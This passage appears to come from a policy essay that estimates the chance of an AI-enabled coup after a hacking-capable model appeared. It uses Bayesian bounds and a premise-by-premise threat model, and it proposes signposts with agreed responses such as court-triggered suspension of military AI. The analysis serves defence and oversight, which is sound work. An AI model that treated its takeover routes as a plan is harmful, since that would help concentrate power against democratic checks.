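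The argument also concerns who has access. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. This makes attacks harder, but one private company decided who could defend themselves, and a government that wanted the same protection had to ask Anthropic for it.

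How much the estimate should rise depends on how surprising Mythos was. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup in a rich democracy by 2040. That figure already averaged over futures with and without such a model by the end of 2026. If the forecaster thought the model had a 50 percent chance of appearing by then, its appearance can at most double the estimate, because

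P(coup | model) = P(coup and model) / P(model) ≤ 2% / 50% = 4%.

A rise from 2 to 9 percent is justified only if the forecaster had given the model at most a 22 percent chance of appearing.

Even doubling the estimate is probably too much. That would mean an AI-enabled coup by 2040 was impossible unless a model like Mythos appeared by the end of 2026. AI was likely to become good at hacking whether or not anyone later attempted a coup. If the chance of seeing such a model by the end of 2026 was 60 percent in futures with a coup and 50 percent in the others, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 and the estimate rises from 2 percent to 2.4 percent.

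Breaking the risk down by route gives a similar result. If hacking military systems accounted for a quarter of the original 2 percent, and Mythos doubled the risk from that route, the total would rise to 2.5 percent. These inputs are guesses, but a much larger increase would require a reason to think Mythos also made other routes easier.

A coup that relies on hacking also depends on armies using autonomous weapons on a large scale, which they do not yet do. Mythos is evidence about what AI can do, so it bears mainly on premise 1 and gives little information about whether officers, courts or legislatures would resist a coup. The concern about access has weakened in one respect, because Anthropic's exclusive position ended within months, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a critical level of hacking ability. But as such models spread, more potential plotters could gain access to them.

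The argument therefore justifies a small increase in the probability estimate for most forecasters and a larger one for those whom Mythos surprised. It supports repairing military software more strongly than adopting severe restrictions, because no plausible update from 2 percent would reach the probability at which restrictions have the lowest expected loss.

### Signposts for the premises

Useful signposts need clear thresholds, and each should give information about a particular premise. The thresholds and responses in this table are illustrative.

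| Premise | Signpost | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can replace the people rulers depend on | In an exercise, an army holds a city district for 30 days using armed machines with no human operators | Limit how many such machines any one commander can direct |
| 2. A few people control that AI | The best model of one company stays more than 12 months ahead of every rival's | Require the company to give several public bodies access to it |
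| 3. Someone seizes power and the checks fail | A head of government gains the legal power to change the instructions of all military AI alone | Suspend new deployments until the legislature restores a second approval |
| 4. The resulting rule suppresses opposition | Independent researchers find that police AI prevented a nationwide protest movement, not just local unrest | Stop exports of the technology to governments without independent courts |
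| 5. Other states cannot contain it | One country controls more than 80 percent of the world's advanced computing power for AI | Other governments pool their computing power and share defences |

Premise 6, that the regime lasts for generations, has no good early signpost. By the time anyone could observe a regime surviving its founder's death, it would be much too late to prevent the regime from taking power.

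The other signposts could also appear too late. Once an army can hold a district without soldiers, its commander may already be able to ignore a new rule. The response to the first signpost should therefore begin at a lower threshold, perhaps when machines hold a single building for a day. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, but these waste little money if the measures are cheap.

Signposts for AI are also easier to hide than the level of Lake Mead, which anyone can check. A company may keep its best model secret for months, and an army may not publish the results of its exercises. If neither reports anything, how far a forecaster should lower the estimate depends on how likely an independent observer was to notice the signpost. The absence of a warning would be much more informative if inspectors had access to unreleased models.

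The people who must respond may also be unwilling to. A president who has just gained sole control of military AI is unlikely to suspend it. For premise 3 in particular, a court or an audit office should therefore decide whether a signpost has appeared, and the response should take effect without the president's consent.
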